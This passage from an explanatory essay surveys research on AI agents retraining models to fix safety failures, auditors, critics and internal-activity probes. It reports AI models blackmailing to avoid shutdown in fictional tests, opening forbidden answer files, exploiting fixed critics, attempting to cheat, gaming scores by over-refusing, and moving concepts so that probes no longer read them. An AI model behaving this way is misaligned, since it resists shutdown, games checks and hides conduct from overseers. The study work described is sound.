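$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \text{closed}(b)\right)^{1/n}$$

which means multiplying the shares together and taking the $n$th root. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give a score of zero, while three shares of 0.5 give 0.5. An ordinary average would put the first method ahead, at 0.6, although it did nothing for one form of the failure. A method also scores zero if it makes any benchmark worse.

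The combined score can hide large differences between benchmarks. On sycophancy, the best method closed 68 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 per cent on another. Its combined score was only 26 per cent, so it must have closed less than 10 per cent on the third.

### Ten failures

These are the best scores that Chen and colleagues report for each failure:

| Failure | What the primary model does wrong | Gap closed (%) |
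|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | Under pressure, says something it otherwise treats as false | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that is disguised | 67 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60 |
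| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it should not | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden test, but some hidden tests closely resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden test used different games from the same collection, and for privacy it used a different regulation from the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden tests in which the failure had the same underlying cause as in the visible ones, so a fix for lying under pressure did not have to work on a model that lies because someone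 instructs it to.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues then ran two further checks on whichever leading method had the best hidden-test score. They repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held. They also ran behavioural audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays a user, invents a situation likely to bring out the failure, and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the least safe. The retrained models were safer than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

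The audits are better evidence than the hidden tests because nobody had used them to select these methods. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the user and judged the results, so the audits would miss any bad behaviour it fails to detect.

The retrained models also lost some general ability. The evaluator tested each one on 700 questions about academic knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It rejected a method only if the 95 per cent interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the original model's, so a model could lose around 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The first version of the study said the methods preserved general capability, and the revised version changed this to "largely preserving".

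### A wider update channel

The agents' freedom to change the training method seems to have mattered more than their freedom to choose the data. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with tighter rules:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public datasets | 6.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5 |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7 |
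| Any training method and any permitted data | 26.4 |

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. The winning method in the last row trained the model to imitate a copy of itself whose internal signals had been altered to make it less inclined to agree with users. Each row comes from a single search on one failure, so the exact figures could easily change. But the agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning with free data came last, even though they proposed more methods than any other team.

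### Thirty ideas from human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the study's team implemented each idea and trained the primary model with it three times.

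The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, for example, the best human idea closed 10 per cent of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67 per cent. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the GPUs. The human researchers received $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours of work.

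Chen and colleagues argue against treating this as a direct comparison because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents could see which benchmark had lowered a method's score and try again. Being unable to revise was a serious handicap under a scoring rule that gives zero for a single slip, and every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

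The other reason is that the agents' figure is the best score among about 150 methods, so some of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random error that had a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about five points too high.

Anthropic's summary of the study highlights a larger contrast on deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. The first figure averages the winning methods from several searches, while the second averages all six human proposals, good and bad. When Anthropic compares the best result from each group, it puts the agents' lead at 20 per cent.

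The best human and AI methods for reducing deception also shared the central idea of training the model towards its own honest answers. Chen and colleagues tested whether human ideas would help the agents by starting 30 new searches from those ideas. These searches did about as well as 30 that started without them. But all the agents could read the published literature, much of it by human researchers, and they relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used the same published approach. The agents' main advantage was probably the number of attempts they could make.

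A separate monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent.

### Retraining a stronger model

In the main experiments, a powerful model retrained much weaker ones. Developers may eventually need an existing model to help train its more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried a mild version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. The two models are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

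Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods, and it had to address all ten failures together. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but the 65 per cent came from Petri, an audit that Sonnet 5 had also used to choose between datasets, so it was no longer an independent test. The trial also measured only ten failures, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

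An earlier Anthropic experiment gives another reason for caution, because its gains on small open models did not clearly carry over to a production model. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using judgements from a weaker one. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method improved Claude Sonnet 4, the production model, by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

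### Training close to the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which a model improved greatly on a test but hardly at all elsewhere. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes misbehaved to protect themselves or their goals, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team first tried to correct this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on invented scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI assistant resisted the temptation. They later tried conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

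The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

| Further training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22 |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 30 | About 3 |
| More scenarios of that kind | 85 | About 1 |
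| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 | About 1 |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of the models' behaviour, and it showed a difference between the last two datasets, which otherwise look equally good. In that assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall result, and training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, showed the same pattern. Its training had included scenarios like the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on scenarios like the tests.

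For the advice data to work, a model had to rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, so being different from the test was not enough. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice data worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour.

Another approach also carried over to situations unlike the training data. The team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents also remained after later reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents' improvements would last through such training.

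### What happens when an auditor selects by benchmark

An auditor with only the three tests would have rated the advice and the 85 million tokens of similar scenarios about equally, so it would have had no reason to choose the advice. A slightly better score for the scenarios could have led it to choose them wrongly. Training on the scenarios would also have made the tests less useful as a warning. Kutasov and colleagues call training close to a test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

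Chen and colleagues' system guards against this problem by banning benchmark data from training, requiring progress on several benchmarks at once, and keeping one test hidden. To see how much the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that were normally part of the score, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other (−12 per cent).

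That method still closed 69 per cent of the gap on the study's usual hidden test for prompt injection, so anyone relying on that test alone would have thought the repair worked well in general. A single hidden test can miss the same weakness that the training benchmark misses.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by benchmark score, then audited four from each ranking with Petri, where a lower score means a safer model.

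| Model | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agents' training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audits came between the lowest-ranked method and the middle of the ranking. For deception, the lowest-ranked method slightly improved the benchmark score but made the model less safe in the audit. Four methods for each failure are too few to establish where the benefit levels off. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks beyond a certain point, or that such small models may be unable to get much safer with so little training.

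In one search on sycophancy, agents limited to methods an AI judge considered novel closed 34 per cent of the gap on the benchmark, compared with 23 per cent for agents without that restriction at the same stage. But their winning method did worse in the Petri audit and was barely safer than the original model. An auditor would do better to shortlist methods by benchmark score, then choose between them with an audit the agents had not optimised for.

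Agents can also score well by making a model refuse more requests, which makes it less useful. Chen and colleagues had agents spend a week improving two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using Petri to score ten kinds of harm together. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48 per cent, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse more harmless requests. The best permitted method reached only 22 per cent. Of the 73 methods the evaluator rejected for that model, 69 had increased unnecessary refusals.

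Some failures have no benchmark, perhaps because they are new or very rare. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They propose training a model on the failures of earlier AI systems to predict which new failures a successor might develop, so that developers know what to test for.

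## Who sets the auditor's objective and what checks it

Someone has to decide which faults to measure before AI agents can train a fault out of a model, and someone has to make a similar choice in every self-auditing system.

| Case | What the auditor reads | What it optimises | Who chose that | What it may change | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military robot | Predicted and reported damage | Nothing; it adds up weighted harm until it reaches a limit | The designers, by hand | Which weapons the robot may use (it can only remove them) | Operators, who can override it |
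| Bias correction | Predictions and recorded outcomes | Small residuals in every group it can recognise | Researchers; engineers pick the features | Predictions | Held-out outcomes and live tests |
| Health risk score | Costs, diagnoses and test results | Nothing; researchers compared illness at equal scores | The researchers | The target, with the manufacturer's agreement | The manufacturer's own data |
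| Video recommender | Questionnaire answers and the ranking model's features | Ranking satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones | Kuaishou | The ranking model's features and training | A seven-day live test |
| Reward design | Reward code and training records | The simulator's measure of success | The tasks' designers or, in one system, a language model | The whole reward | Retraining from new random starts; sometimes human viewers |
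| Simulated outcomes | Simulated purchases; imagined videos of a robot arm | Picking the better advice; spotting overrated movements | The researchers | Training data | A study with 200 people; a conventional simulator |
| Proof verification | The problem and the proof | Matching mathematicians' scores and reporting only real faults | DeepSeek | The proof writer's reward | A meta-verifier; mathematicians' marks |
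| Answer review | The question and the draft answer | Correct answers, or critiques that people prefer | Whoever writes the instructions or trains the reviewer | Usually one output | Repairs and spoils on verified answers |
| Agents that retrain models | Benchmark scores and earlier code | The share of the gap closed on several benchmarks | The researchers | Any of the model's weights | A hidden test, ability tests and behavioural audits |

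People chose the objective in every row except one, a reward-design system in which a language model invented its own measures of success. Self-auditing therefore still depends on people deciding what counts as good, though that decision may be easier. For example, nobody can write a formula for a worthwhile video, but people can fairly easily decide that a video marked "Satisfied" should rank above one marked "Dissatisfied".

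Many of the checks measure the auditor's own objective again on new cases, which shows whether the auditor met the objective but cannot show that the objective was wrong. An auditor that made the health score predict costs more accurately would have passed any test on new cost records. Exposing a wrong objective requires measuring something else, such as illness instead of cost, or running a behavioural audit instead of the benchmarks that a team of agents has spent two days optimising. Most of the checks also came from the people who had chosen the objective, or from their employer, and those people and employers had little reason to measure something else.

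A check on the auditor matters more when the auditor can change more. The robot's auditor had almost no check, but it could only take weapons away. An auditor allowed to change any of a model's weights can do damage that none of its benchmarks measure.

### The regress argument

There is a simple argument that self-auditing cannot work. A primary model needs an auditor because its objective may be wrong. The auditor's objective may be wrong for the same reasons, so the auditor needs an auditor too. The chain of auditors either never ends or ends with an objective that nobody has checked.

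Auditing can still be useful, though this argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee. Suppose a primary model makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of cases, an auditor misses a tenth of those mistakes, and a second auditor misses a tenth of what the first one missed. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 and then 0.1 per cent, even though nobody has checked the second auditor.

There are two reasons to hope that an auditor can correct the primary model. First, checking an answer can be easier than finding it. It may take a while to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, but anyone can confirm that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) works. Second, the auditor can have evidence that the primary model lacked. A lender's auditor does not have to be better than the lending model at judging applicants if it can read the repayment records a year later.

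But checking is not always easier. Establishing that a long program or proof contains no mistakes can be very hard, and DeepSeek's meta-verifier did not have to do this. Extra evidence also doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing, as the cost records did.

Some objectives also depend on value judgments that evidence cannot settle, such as how many civilian deaths a military target could justify. For these judgments, the chain of review has to end with people who have the authority to decide and can be held responsible for the decision.

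Adding another auditor is therefore worthwhile if it has an easier task or better evidence than the previous one. A series of language models that all read the same text may have neither. The calculation above also depends on the auditors failing on different cases and staying as accurate as they were at the start, two conditions that often don't hold.

### When two models make the same mistakes

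Suppose a primary model and its auditor are each wrong about 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent of cases. If they are wrong about exactly the same cases, both are wrong 10 per cent of the time and the audit catches nothing. In general, when each has an error rate of $p$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

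where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation | Both wrong (% of cases) | Primary model's errors that the auditor misses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 100 |

Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between the two models' errors makes the auditor miss nearly three times as many of the primary model's errors as it would if the two were independent.

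Repeated readings by one model are far from independent, as the test of eight readings of each proof showed. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Verify Less, Evolve More*. They trained an auditor to predict whether a proposed change to a machine learning program would improve it, and had it read each proposal 16 times. They treated a verdict as uncertain when at least four readings disagreed with the majority. This rule flagged about 70 per cent of the auditor's errors. In the rest, at least 13 of the 16 readings gave the same wrong verdict.

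Models from different companies may share fewer errors, but how often they agree makes it hard to tell whether they do. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revised texts, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges chose the same best revision for 89.5 per cent of the prompts. When neither judge rated two revisions of the same text as tied, they agreed on the better one 77.9 per cent of the time.

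The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because two very different situations could produce it. The judges could each be right 87 per cent of the time with independent errors, in which case both would be wrong on about 2 per cent of the comparisons. Or they could each be right only 60 per cent of the time and both be wrong on 29 per cent. Telling these situations apart would require verified answers, which don't exist for creative writing.

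Using a different company's model also doesn't correct errors that come from the data. If two companies each trained a health score on costs, both scores would underestimate the needs of Black patients, however different the models were. Giving the auditor a different kind of evidence is more likely to make its errors independent than giving the same evidence to a different model.

### Why training against an auditor makes it less accurate

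An auditor's accuracy depends on the cases it sees, and training the primary model changes those cases. Suppose a lending model writes an explanation of each decision, and an auditor judges 997 of 1,000 explanations correctly. The other three are bad explanations that it approves, all citing invented regulations. If the lending model is rewarded for passing the audit, and inventing a regulation is easier than assessing the loan properly, training will make invented regulations more common. Once half of the explanations contain one, the same auditor will be wrong about half the time.

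According to Wang and colleagues, such openings always exist because an auditor reduces complicated work to a simple score, so very different pieces of work receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may both get full marks, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

There is also a purely statistical effect. An auditor's score can be written as

$$e(x) = q(x) + \delta(x)$$

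where $q(x)$ is the true quality of output $x$ and $\delta(x)$ is the auditor's error. Choosing outputs with a high score selects for high quality and also for errors in the output's favour. Once quality stops improving, the score can rise further only through larger errors.

Han, Hu and Liu recorded an extreme case in October 2026 in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. They trained a small language model (105 million parameters) to solve the puzzle of making 24 from four numbers. A program could check finished answers, but the researchers also wanted feedback on unfinished ones, so they trained a critic to predict the chance that an answer in progress would turn out to be correct. They then repeatedly adjusted the model's weights to raise this prediction.

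In one version, the critic never changed after its initial training. In the other, the researchers refitted the critic's final layers after every update, using newly checked answers from the current model. Before either kind of training, the model solved 44.0 per cent of puzzles it had not seen.

| Critic | Best accuracy during training (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 49.3 | 0.5 |
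| Refitted after every update | 58.2 | 57.5 |

The fixed critic helped at first. After 250 updates, it predicted a success rate of about 95 per cent on the training puzzles, but the true rate was 78 per cent. After 1,500 updates, it predicted almost exactly 100 per cent, and the true rate was zero. Han and colleagues found that the model exploited every critic they used within a few hundred updates unless they refitted it, even when they started with a better one.

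The refitted critic's predictions stayed realistic because it kept receiving correct answers from outside. After each update, the program checked the model's attempts at 32 new puzzles, for a total of 48,000 checked answers over 1,500 updates. Every ten updates, the researchers also tested whether the critic could still tell successes from failures, and gave it extra training if it could not. Refitting the critic's whole network instead of just its final layers did not improve accuracy, which reached only 49.7 per cent at best.

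An auditor does not always fail this fast. Bai and colleagues also trained a model using only a fixed auditor's verdicts, with no real tests. On the two tasks they examined, the model generally kept improving for up to 160 training steps. This run was much shorter than Han and colleagues', and the model received only the auditor's approval or rejection of each proposal. Han and colleagues used the critic's internal calculations to find the change that would raise its score the most, which probably made the critic's mistakes much easier to exploit.

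Penalising whatever an auditor detects can also teach a model to conceal a behaviour instead of giving it up.

### Training the auditor and the model in turn

An obvious response is to keep training the auditor as the primary model changes. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues tried this on creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. Each round works like this:

1. The primary model writes a draft.
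2. The auditor, which the researchers call a critic, writes four different critiques of it.
3. The primary model revises the draft four times, once for each critique.
4. A separate judge model scores each critique from 1 to 10. It considers whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the revision followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the text improved.
5. The auditor trains on these scores.
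6. The primary model then trains to prefer successful revisions to its original drafts.

The researchers ran three rounds. For comparison, they also trained the auditor and the primary model once each, with the same total amount of data. These are the primary model's scores on a writing benchmark:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.33 |
| With critiques from a much larger, untrained auditor | 75.41 |
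| With an auditor trained once | 75.96 |
| With the auditor and primary model trained in turn | 76.72 |

Most of the gain came from training on critiques of any reasonable quality. Training the model and its auditor in turn added 0.76 points over training the auditor once, a small improvement that people still noticed. A majority of the three human judges preferred the model trained in turn on 36 of 50 writing prompts and the other model on five, with most of the rest tied.

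Training the auditor on the model it would advise also helped. An auditor trained to help the primary model raised that model's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.29 for one trained to help a smaller model. In a separate comparison, the judge rated larger models' critiques more highly, but those critiques led to little extra improvement in the revised texts.

However, the judge never changed, and it supplied all of the auditor's rewards. If it favored flowery prose, the auditor could have learned to recommend such prose and the primary model to write it. The human preferences and the benchmark, which used a different evaluator, are some evidence against this. But Wang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots instead of removing them. Three rounds may be too few for this to show.

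Training the two models in turn therefore needs information from outside the pair. Bai and colleagues show that this can be done without testing every change. They trained their auditor on about 26,500 program changes that had already been tested, then used it to help train a model that proposes such changes. When the auditor's 16 readings of a change mostly agreed, the researchers used its verdict as the reward. Otherwise, they ran the changed program and used the real result.

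Only 36.3 per cent of the proposals needed a real test. With a limit of 10,000 tests, the researchers could train for about 110 steps instead of 40. The smaller of their two models scored 25.21 on a set of machine learning tasks, compared with 19.57 when every proposal was tested. The saving is in tests, not total computing, because reading every proposal 16 times also takes computing power.

An auditor trained on real results can still fail if its objective is badly chosen. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues kept updating the auditor while agents improved a program. Rewarding the auditor only for correct predictions raised the final program's score in four of eight comparisons. They suggest that as the program gets better, fewer changes improve it, so the auditor can become more accurate by predicting that nothing will help. An auditor that does this is useless for choosing what to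 try next. Another method used the same test results but trained the auditor to imitate the reasoning of a copy of itself that had seen the actual scores. This method raised the final score in all eight comparisons.

### Goodfire's rewards from inside the model

An auditor can also read the primary model's internal signals. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, published a method for this in November 2026. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use a probe, a very small model that reads another model's internal activity and estimates how strongly a particular concept is present. The training loss becomes

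$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary loss for doing the task badly, $\omega$ measures the unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Probes are attractive because they may be able to distinguish a model that solves a problem from one that earns the same reward by finding the answers, which a test of the result alone cannot do. Goodfire had already used probes to reward a model for making factually correct claims, in *Features as Rewards* (2026). That paper argues that a large reward model trained on limited data can fit the data in many ways, some of which fail on new cases. A probe is much simpler because it only reads information the model already represents.

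Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes the clearest test. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. After ordinary training, the models opened it almost every time. When training included a penalty based on a probe for cheating, they almost never did. The effect carried over to chess problems, where the model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99 per cent of the time and the one trained with it less than 1 per cent.

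Fel and colleagues can also let a model recognise a concept but stop it from using the concept in its decisions. For example, a program that screens job applications might represent an applicant's gender, but the score it gives should not depend on gender. The researchers find the direction in which the model's internal activity changes with the concept, then penalise the model if shifting the activity in that direction changes its output.

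They tested this on a classifier that told land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, every land bird had land behind it and every water bird had water, so the labels could not show whether the model should use the bird or the background. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6 per cent. The versions of the penalty raised it to between 93 and 97.7 per cent.

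The missing information came from 128 extra images, which showed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. As with the other auditors, people had to know what might be wrong and supply data that revealed it.

The method trains a model against the same probe that people might want to use to monitor it. Fel and colleagues describe three ways in which the probe can stop working:

- The model represents the concept in a different direction, where the original probe does not look. A new probe of the same kind can find it.
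- The concept disappears from that part of the network. A probe there finds nothing, though the concept may still be readable elsewhere.
- The concept remains in a more complicated pattern that a simple probe cannot read.

All three happened in the bird experiments. When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the model moved the background information to another one. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps let the penalty follow the information, and accuracy on the worst group rose from about 85 to 95 per cent. In a test of an older technique for erasing a concept, a newly trained simple probe barely detected the background (AUC 0.59), but a more flexible probe still detected it almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98). Anyone relying on the simple probe would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

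The probe's reliability also depends on how the penalty enters training. If the penalty only makes the model less likely to produce outputs that the probe flags, the original probe stays largely reliable. But the probe gets much worse if training can also adjust the internal activity it reads, even when the model has stopped cheating. In most of the settings Fel and colleagues tested, training a new simple probe made the concept readable again.

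Updating the probe is not always best. In an experiment on harmful answers, a fixed probe that read a frozen copy of the original model reduced harm more than continuously updated probes did, for the same level of usefulness. This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' result, but the set-ups differ. Here the frozen copy reads the new model's text, so the new model can lower its score only by changing that text, not by rearranging its own internal activity.

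The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, and Booth says the models tested were roughly 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more clearly, which would make probes more accurate, but it has not shown this for its method at that scale. It also has a commercial interest in the result because it rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the work "could be a breakthrough", but said its usefulness would depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the internal patterns.

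That effort continues after training starts, because replacing a probe that has stopped working takes new examples with and without the concept, which somebody has to label correctly. The designers of a probe for cheating also have to decide what counts as cheating. This was clear in the maths test, where the instructions forbade opening the answer file. It is less clear whether a model is cheating if it searches the internet for a similar problem, or guesses the answer and works backwards. The probe's results will depend on what the designers decided when they chose the examples.
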